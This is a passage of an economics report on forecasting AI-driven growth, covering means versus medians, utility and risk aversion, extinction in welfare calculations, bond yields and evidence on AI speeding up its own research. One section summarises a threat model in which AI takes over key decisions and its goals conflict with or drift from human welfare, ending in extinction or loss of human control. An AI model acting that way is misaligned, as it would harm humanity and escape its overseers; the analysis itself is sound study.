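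The effect of a 0.9 percent chance of growth above the cap on the mean depends on how fast that growth would be. If annual growth were 10 percent in that case and 2 percent otherwise, mean output after 20 years would be 1.5 times today's, about the same as without the 0.9 percent chance. If it were 30 percent instead of 10, mean output would be 3.2 times today's. Capped results cannot distinguish these two cases, although a quarter of the AI experts thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16 percent or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

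The cap also matters for the survey's finding that economists disagree more about economics than about AI, because that calculation squares the extra growth expected from rapid progress. For someone who expects 30 percent growth with rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise, the cap cuts the extra growth from 27.5 percentage points to 7.5, and its square by a factor of 13. Few economists in the survey held such views, so the finding probably holds for the surveyed group. It would be less reliable for a group with more supporters of explosive growth.

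### When there is no mean

For some distributions the mean does not exist at all. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that the economy doubles once in 20 years, a one-in-four chance that it doubles twice, a one-in-eight chance that it doubles three times, and so on without end. The mean is:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

If output has a 1/2 chance of doubling, a 1/4 chance of quadrupling, and so on, each possibility is half as likely as the one before but twice as large. Each therefore adds 1 to the mean, which is infinite because the possibilities never end. The median is still finite, since there is an even chance that output will at most double.

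Growth models with an economic singularity cause the same problem more abruptly. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to a model in which output becomes infinite before 2060, mean output in 2060 is infinite, whatever the other 99 percent of the distribution looks like.

Physical limits would make the mean finite, but its value would then depend on the limit. In the doubling example, a limit of 13 doublings, or about 8,000 times today's output, gives a mean of 14 times today's output. A limit of 20 doublings gives a mean of 21 times. A forecaster could not calculate mean output in 20 years' time without knowing how large an economy the Earth could support.

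The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind in 2009, about catastrophic climate change. Scientists cannot rule out that rising carbon dioxide will warm the planet far more than their central estimates suggest, and they have few observations for judging how unlikely that is. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can leave a "fat" tail, in which the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. If each remaining unit of consumption also becomes more valuable as people approach destitution, the harm can grow faster than the probability shrinks. The average value of securing a little more consumption for the future then becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to protect against an unlikely catastrophe.

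Weitzman did not recommend that. He argued that a cost-benefit calculation may depend mainly on assumptions about the extremes, such as the worst loss the analyst will consider, even when those assumptions look like technical details. William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that people near zero consumption would place unlimited value on a little more.

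In forecasts of AI and growth, a very small chance of enormous output can dominate the mean, and a very small chance of disaster can dominate any measure that gives great weight to destitution. New data will not quickly show how likely these outcomes are, because decades of ordinary growth are compatible with many different probabilities of a rare boom or collapse.

### What the extra output is worth

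People do not value every additional dollar equally. A family that goes from $20,000 to $40,000 a year gains more than one that goes from $1 million to $1,020,000. Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. The usual one has a single parameter, *γ* (gamma), called relative risk aversion:

utility = consumption^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*)

When *γ* is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When *γ* is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

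The certain equivalent is the guaranteed level of output that would be as good, on average, as the gamble. With logarithmic utility, one can calculate it by counting doublings. The boom economy in the running example is 128 times the size of the ordinary one, or seven doublings larger. A 10 percent chance of seven extra doublings is worth 0.7 of a doubling, so the certain equivalent is 1.49 × 2^0.7, or about 2.4 times today's output.

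| Relative risk aversion | Certain equivalent after 20 years | Steady growth that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | 20.3 times today's output | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 times | 9.5% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2.4 times | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1.65 times | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.53 times | 2.1% |

When *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling however high consumption rises. With a *γ* of 2, the certain equivalent would be 1.65 times today's output even if the boom produced infinite output. The certain equivalent therefore lacks the mean's extreme sensitivity to the size of the boom. It still depends on the chance of a boom, and with the same *γ*, a 30 percent chance would raise it to 2.1 times today's output.

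Measuring outcomes by utility reduces the value of a gain much more when the gain depends on a few extreme outcomes than when it occurs in most outcomes. Sytsma did a similar calculation with the RAND simulations, adding up each economy's output through 2045 and discounting future output by 8 percent a year. With a *γ* of 0.5, Tool World would need 23 percent more output to be as good as Agent World. With a *γ* of 10, which is extremely cautious, it would still need 10 percent more. Agent World keeps an advantage even then because it is ahead in 98 percent of the runs.

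These calculations treat the country as one person who receives all the output. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, workers as a group receive almost none of the extra output. Without redistribution, that boom would be worth almost nothing to a household that lives on wages, and the household's certain equivalent would be close to the ordinary path. So the value of the tail depends on who owns the machines as well as how people feel about risk.

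### How extinction should enter

Some forecasters who expect very fast growth also think AI could kill everyone, and averages represent that possibility poorly. Suppose the ordinary path in the running example still has a 90 percent chance, but the boom and human extinction within the 20 years each have a 5 percent chance.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median growth | 2% a year |
| Mean growth, counting extinction as −100% | −1.7% a year |
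| Mean output after 20 years | 10.8 times today's |
| Steady growth that would produce the mean output | 12.7% a year |
| Certain equivalent, with risk aversion of 1 or more | Zero |

The two means differ even on whether the economy grows. Mean output is high because the boom adds a great deal to the sum, while a world with no people adds zero. The certainty equivalent is zero because, under the standard formula, zero consumption is infinitely bad, which also drives Weitzman's result.

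Economists avoid this problem by giving life a positive value and multiplying each future year's utility by the chance that people are alive to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the total as:

∫ e^(−*ρt*) × *u*(*C*(*t*)) × *M*(*t*) d*t*

Here *u*(*C*(*t*)) is the utility from consumption in year *t*, *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, and *M*(*t*) is the probability that humanity survives until year *t*. If the risk of extinction is a constant *m* per year, *M*(*t*) is e^(−*mt*), and the risk has the same effect as adding *m* to *ρ*. With a *ρ* of 1 percent and steady utility, a one-off extinction risk of 10 percent removes a tenth of the total value of the future, while a continuing risk of 1 percent a year removes half.

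Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* examines how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends on whether utility has a ceiling. In a simplified version of the problem, output is 190 times today's with AI if humanity survives and 1.49 times today's without AI, and people value a year of life at six times their current annual consumption. If only utility in the twentieth year counts, AI is worth an extinction risk of up to 43 percent with logarithmic utility, but only up to 9.5 percent with a *γ* of 2, which puts a ceiling on utility. Infinite output would raise the second limit only to 9.6 percent.

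The 43 percent is more a reason not to rely on logarithmic utility for this question than a reason to accept such odds. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose lives would make extinction a greater loss, and any gains in health or lifespan, which would make AI more valuable.

Growiec and Prettner criticise Jones for treating extinction as a one-off risk. They argue that an AI system could share human goals when people hand decisions over to it but drift from those goals later. They find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk. If the risk could not fall to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI. This preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

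Their account also links extinction to growth. They divide the future into four questions: whether AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives (*p*₁), whether it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and, if they do not, whether it fails to correct them when they go wrong later (*p*₄). The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is:

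*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Explosive growth and extinction are therefore both possible only after a takeover. In one of their illustrations, all four probabilities are 50 percent, which gives a 19 percent chance of disaster and a 6 percent chance of a boom that people survive. In another, the probabilities are 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent, which gives a 15 percent chance of disaster and a 65 percent chance of a good boom. The chance of disaster is similar in both cases but the chance of a good boom is very different, so a single figure for extinction risk leaves out most of what a growth forecaster needs to know.

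Other growth models do not require a takeover. In GATE, for example, growth comes from AI workers and investment, and the calculation does not depend on who makes the decisions. If people could stay in charge of an economy growing by 30 percent a year, the odds of a boom and the odds of extinction would be less closely connected. Either way, a forecaster can report the chance of survival separately and then describe growth assuming people survive.

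### Which numbers to publish

The best single number depends on how bad different errors are. The median minimises the average size of the error, and the mean minimises the average squared error, which gives large misses much more weight. If overestimating output is three times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount, the best number is the 25th percentile. A forecaster who publishes for many readers cannot know how bad each error would be for all of them, so it helps to publish more than one number.

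| Format | The running example in that format | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Median and mean together | Median output 1.49 times today's and mean output 20.3 times | The odds of a boom. A 1% chance of output about 1,900 times today's gives the same two numbers. |
| Conditional forecasts with odds | 2% growth (90% chance) or 30% growth (10% chance) | The uncertainty within each scenario |
| Chance of passing a threshold | 10% chance that growth averages more than 10% | How far above 10% growth would go |

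The median suits a budget office's main forecast for the same reason that the CBO aims for the middle of the range. In the running example, an office that planned around the mean would collect about 7 percent of the revenue it expected in nine cases out of ten. But the median alone doesn't show that the tax system might face an economy in which machines do most of the work. A conditional forecast with odds lets the office estimate tax revenue and benefit payments in a boom and decide how much to spend preparing for it. Publishing the mean next to the median would be less useful, since an official who sees 1.49 and 20.3 knows that the tail matters but not what it contains.

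An investor can use the mean more directly, because a shareholder can lose no more than the stake. Suppose a share would be worth 100 times its price in a boom and nothing otherwise. With a 10 percent chance of a boom, the mean payoff is ten times the stake and the median payoff is zero. An investor who went by the median would never buy, while one who invested everything because of the mean would lose it all nine times out of ten. An investor with logarithmic utility would put in about 9 percent of their wealth. This calculation requires the odds and the size of the payoff, so a conditional forecast with odds is more useful than either average. Boom payoffs are also worth less than the simple mean suggests, because they arrive when other people are rich and the investor's other assets may have risen sharply.

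An average is least useful to a safety regulator, because high expected output does not compensate for an unacceptable chance of disaster. Regulators of other dangerous technologies often limit the probability of a serious accident, and a forecast of the probability of crossing a threshold fits that kind of rule. Such forecasts are also easy to check over time by counting how often events given a 5 percent chance occurred.

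Growth above 10 percent is a poor threshold for safety, because a well-run boom would exceed it and a catastrophe could begin while growth was still 3 percent. A regulator needs to know the chance of losing control of an AI system, or of an accident above a certain size, and would learn more from a growth forecast that included the chance of disaster in each scenario. A 10 percent chance of a boom calls for very different rules if one boom in 100 would end in disaster than if one in three would.

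## What markets, productivity data and AI research say about the odds

Forecasters who weight a boom by its probability can use more than surveys to estimate that probability. Investors lend money for up to 30 years, so their expectations of growth should affect interest rates. Productivity and capital's share of income should start to rise before growth explodes. AI companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do.

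### Why expecting a boom should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises until enough people are willing to lend. Economists call the relationship the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = *ρ* + *γ* × expected growth

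Here *ρ* measures impatience, *γ* is relative risk aversion, and growth means growth in consumption per person. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1. Growth of 1 percent a year then gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If *γ* were 2, 30 percent growth would give a rate of 61 percent.

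Expected extinction also raises the real interest rate, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction raises the rate by about one percentage point. A very high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using forecasts for 89 countries and inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates also tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few separate 20-year periods to compare. Growth in the data varies by only a few percentage points, so applying the result to 30 percent growth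 is a long extrapolation.

The link can also fail in theory. If AI keeps inventing products that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. Uncertainty also weakens the link, because people save more when the future is less predictable. With a *γ* of 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points. If the standard deviation of growth also rose from 2 to 10 percentage points, the added uncertainty would offset 1.9 of those points under the standard formula.

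### How a bond prices a small chance of a boom

In the previous section's example, the economy has a 90 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance of growing by 30 percent. A bond in this economy pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. By then, people will be 1.22 times as rich as today if growth is 2 percent and 13.8 times as rich if it is 30 percent. With a *γ* of 1, the dollar is worth 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82 cents, in the first case and 7 cents in the second. The weighted average is about 75 cents. Discounting for impatience at 1 percent a year for ten years reduces that to 67.5 cents. At that price, the bond yields 4.0 percent a year.

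| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real yield | Growth that the Ramsey rule would infer | Median growth | Mean growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 2% | 9.0% |
| 49% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 2% | 15.7% |
| 100% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 30% | 30.0% |

The growth rate inferred from the yield gives little weight to the boom, because people would then be so rich that an extra dollar would be worth little to them, and it is neither the mean nor the median of investors' beliefs. Doubling growth in the boom would therefore barely change the yield. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would give a yield of 4.1 percent, almost the same as a 10 percent chance of a boom.

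Long bonds give an even weaker signal. A 10 percent chance of a 30-year boom would raise the 30-year yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

### Real yields in late 2026

Chow and colleagues first published their argument in an online post in 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

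Real yields have since risen. The ten-year yield on US inflation-linked bonds was 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In late November, it was 2.78 percent, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, and the 30-year yield was 3.19 percent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026) on the German finance site Aktiencheck. The November yields imply a real rate of about 3.4 percent for the 20 years from 2036. If investors were sure of 30 percent growth by then, that rate would have to be roughly ten times as high.

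In the table above, a new 10 percent chance of a boom would raise the ten-year yield by one percentage point. Investors may have revised their odds this way, but they had other reasons to demand higher yields. Aktiencheck reported that they expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, pointed to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies.

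Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Economists at AMRO, a research body for East and Southeast Asian governments, found that ten-year Treasury yields rose about 0.04 percentage points more on the days the sales were announced than on other days. If none of those rises reversed, they would add up to about half a point over almost four years. AI can therefore raise interest rates because companies borrow to build data centres, even if nobody expects households to become much richer.

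Jens Christensen of the San Francisco Fed and Glenn Rudebusch of the Brookings Institution looked directly for an effect of AI news on the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed (*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, 2026). Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around major AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

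### Why yields fall when AI companies release models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study how bond yields move around AI model releases. Their July 2026 version covers 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was clearest after releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. If a better model makes investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise.

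In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would total about 1.5 percentage points, most of the normal growth rate. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic about growth, so the simple model is probably missing something.

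Some economists doubt that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Caleb Maresca argues that workers who expect to lose their wages, and who cannot invest in AI companies, would save heavily in safe bonds. In his model, as Blockworks describes it, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, good AI news improves the government's finances, which makes its debt safer.

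According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

The bond market is therefore good evidence against treating explosive growth in the next decade as nearly certain. If it were nearly certain, investors would be passing up a huge profit, because they could borrow at 3 percent and invest the money in an economy growing at 30 percent. The bond market is much weaker evidence for leaving superintelligence out of a forecast. A chance of a few percent would have too small an effect on yields to detect among the other things that move them, and if Maresca is right, even a large chance might not raise them.

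### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In one week in October, the Nasdaq 100 index lost 5.5 percent and ten-year Treasury yields fell by 0.17 points, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). Investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic and the finances of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In a second sell-off in early November, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026) concludes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that government deficits, rather than AI, had been pushing yields up.

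If investors lose faith in an AI boom, share prices and real yields should both fall. The October week fits that account, but it fits an ordinary fear of recession equally well, and the November week does not fit. The two episodes point in opposite directions, so they cannot settle the question.

Share prices are also a poor measure of expected growth. They reflect the profits that AI companies will keep, and competition could make AI cheap and widely used while destroying those profits. Even for the whole stock market, faster growth can push prices either way, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them. If profits and dividends grow with the economy, the Ramsey rule gives:

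share price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (*ρ* + (*γ* − 1) × growth)

With a *ρ* of 1 percent and a *γ* of 2, shares are worth 33 times their dividends if growth is 2 percent, but only 17 times if it is 5 percent. The sell-off is a reason to doubt some companies' business plans, but it hardly changes the odds of explosive growth.

### Nordhaus's early-warning signs

William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), looks for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He starts from a model in which computers keep improving and can easily replace labour. In one simulation, computers and other capital become 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth looks normal for decades, passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of all income, and becomes enormous after about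 70 years.

The model predicts six changes along the way:

- Productivity grows faster and faster.
- Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent.
- Prices of capital goods fall ever faster compared with other prices.
- The capital stock grows much faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of all capital.
- Wages rise ever faster.

In the first draft, with data up to about 2014, Nordhaus found no acceleration in productivity or in the fall of capital goods prices. Capital's share of income passed the test, since it had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would not reach 80 percent until about 2100, give or take 20 years.

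Economists disagree about whether more recent data show AI raising productivity. In February 2026, the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, far below the 1.46 million of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was finally raising productivity, since fewer new workers than expected had produced the year's output. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, still saw no sign of AI in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation.

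A single year of good productivity growth would not settle the question. Kishor found that professional forecasters raised their ten-year productivity forecast to 2.5 percent by 2004, just as the internet boom was ending and growth was about to fall to 1.3 percent. Their low 2023 forecast may have come just before growth picked up again.

The share of income going to capital could give a clearer signal. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it rises by about four percentage points a year until 2030, roughly nine times the trend that Nordhaus measured. Such a change would be hard to miss within two years. Jones and Tonetti showed that another sign, information technology's share of business income, has moved in the opposite direction, falling since 2000.

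The tests support moderate forecasts for the next few years but provide little evidence about the 2040s. In Nordhaus's model, the economy approaches the singularity gradually, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. In the task models, growth can also explode when the elasticity is below 1, provided that machines take over the last tasks. In that case, capital's share could stay nearly flat for decades and then jump.

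### What AI does in AI research

Signs of a feedback loop should appear first in AI companies, where AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

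AI agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In projects that need every step, writing that code could limit what agents can complete.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. This implies that the agents are worth about as much as a 43 percent increase in computing power, because staff would accept 70 units with agents in place of 100 without them. That is a large gain for a tool that hardly existed two years ago, but far smaller than the many-fold speedup in an intelligence explosion.

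The Russian technology site iXBT also reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the main ideas behind their newest models to people. According to the same article, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of a combined benchmark score, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole industry since late 2024. If AI were already speeding up its own development dramatically, the difference should be larger.

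Even the speedup so far may have a cause other than AI agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to have helped much, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both changes could come from a new method of training models to reason, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. A one-time improvement in method would not make progress keep accelerating.

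### Can AI choose good experiments?

As agents take over programming, progress depends more on deciding which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert result on each problem was the benchmark.

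The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a given score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this advantage has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. If the trend lasted another year, the advantage would reach 37 times. But the estimated doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives between 12 and 300 times after a year.

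The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. So the models are getting much faster at matching good human work, but their lead over it is growing at the same pace as before. An explosion would also require that lead to grow faster, because reaching the same result sooner helps only until that result is reached.

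Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress. The chance that better taste alone would cause a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as an illustration. The problems they studied also give quick, clear feedback that much real research lacks.

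In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) studied a harder part of the skill, judging experiments before seeing results. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers. AI models acting as auditors rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those as non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. The models' top choices were better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the model's first proposal.

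### Algorithms and computing power

The loop's speed also depends on whether progress comes from ideas or hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had estimated.

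This strengthens the case for explosive growth because, if better algorithms can replace more of the computing power that full automation needs in GATE, a chip shortage will delay automation less. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

The research evidence is the best reason to raise the odds of very capable AI. It supports explosive growth as the central expectation less strongly, because the measured speedup is still modest and concerns one industry.

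### Long-range forecasts

Published odds have lagged behind these developments. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by 15 percent or more in some year before 2070. They answered before ChatGPT's release, so the figure is now mainly a record of how unlikely careful forecasters considered such growth at the time.

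The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates support neither an explosion within ten years nor a forecast that assumes no such AI in the 2040s. The participants answered in April and May, before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and most of the results above came out.

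### How close AI is to the "rapid" scenario

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave AI a 14 percent chance of reaching the "rapid" scenario by the end of 2030. With four years left, AI has met parts of it. In mathematics, it has at least once done years of research in days. It has not done so reliably across research in general, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon. The scenario also requires AI to be as reliable as people and to run capable robots, and the evidence from AI companies' research doesn't cover robots.

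A reader might reasonably double the 14 percent chance of rapid progress for cognitive work and raise it much less for the full scenario. The economists' own growth forecasts would hardly change, because they depend little on that chance. But if rapid progress brought growth of 8 percent a year, roughly what the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario implies for 2025–2029, doubling its chance to 28 percent would raise expected growth for those years from 3.1 to 3.9 percent.
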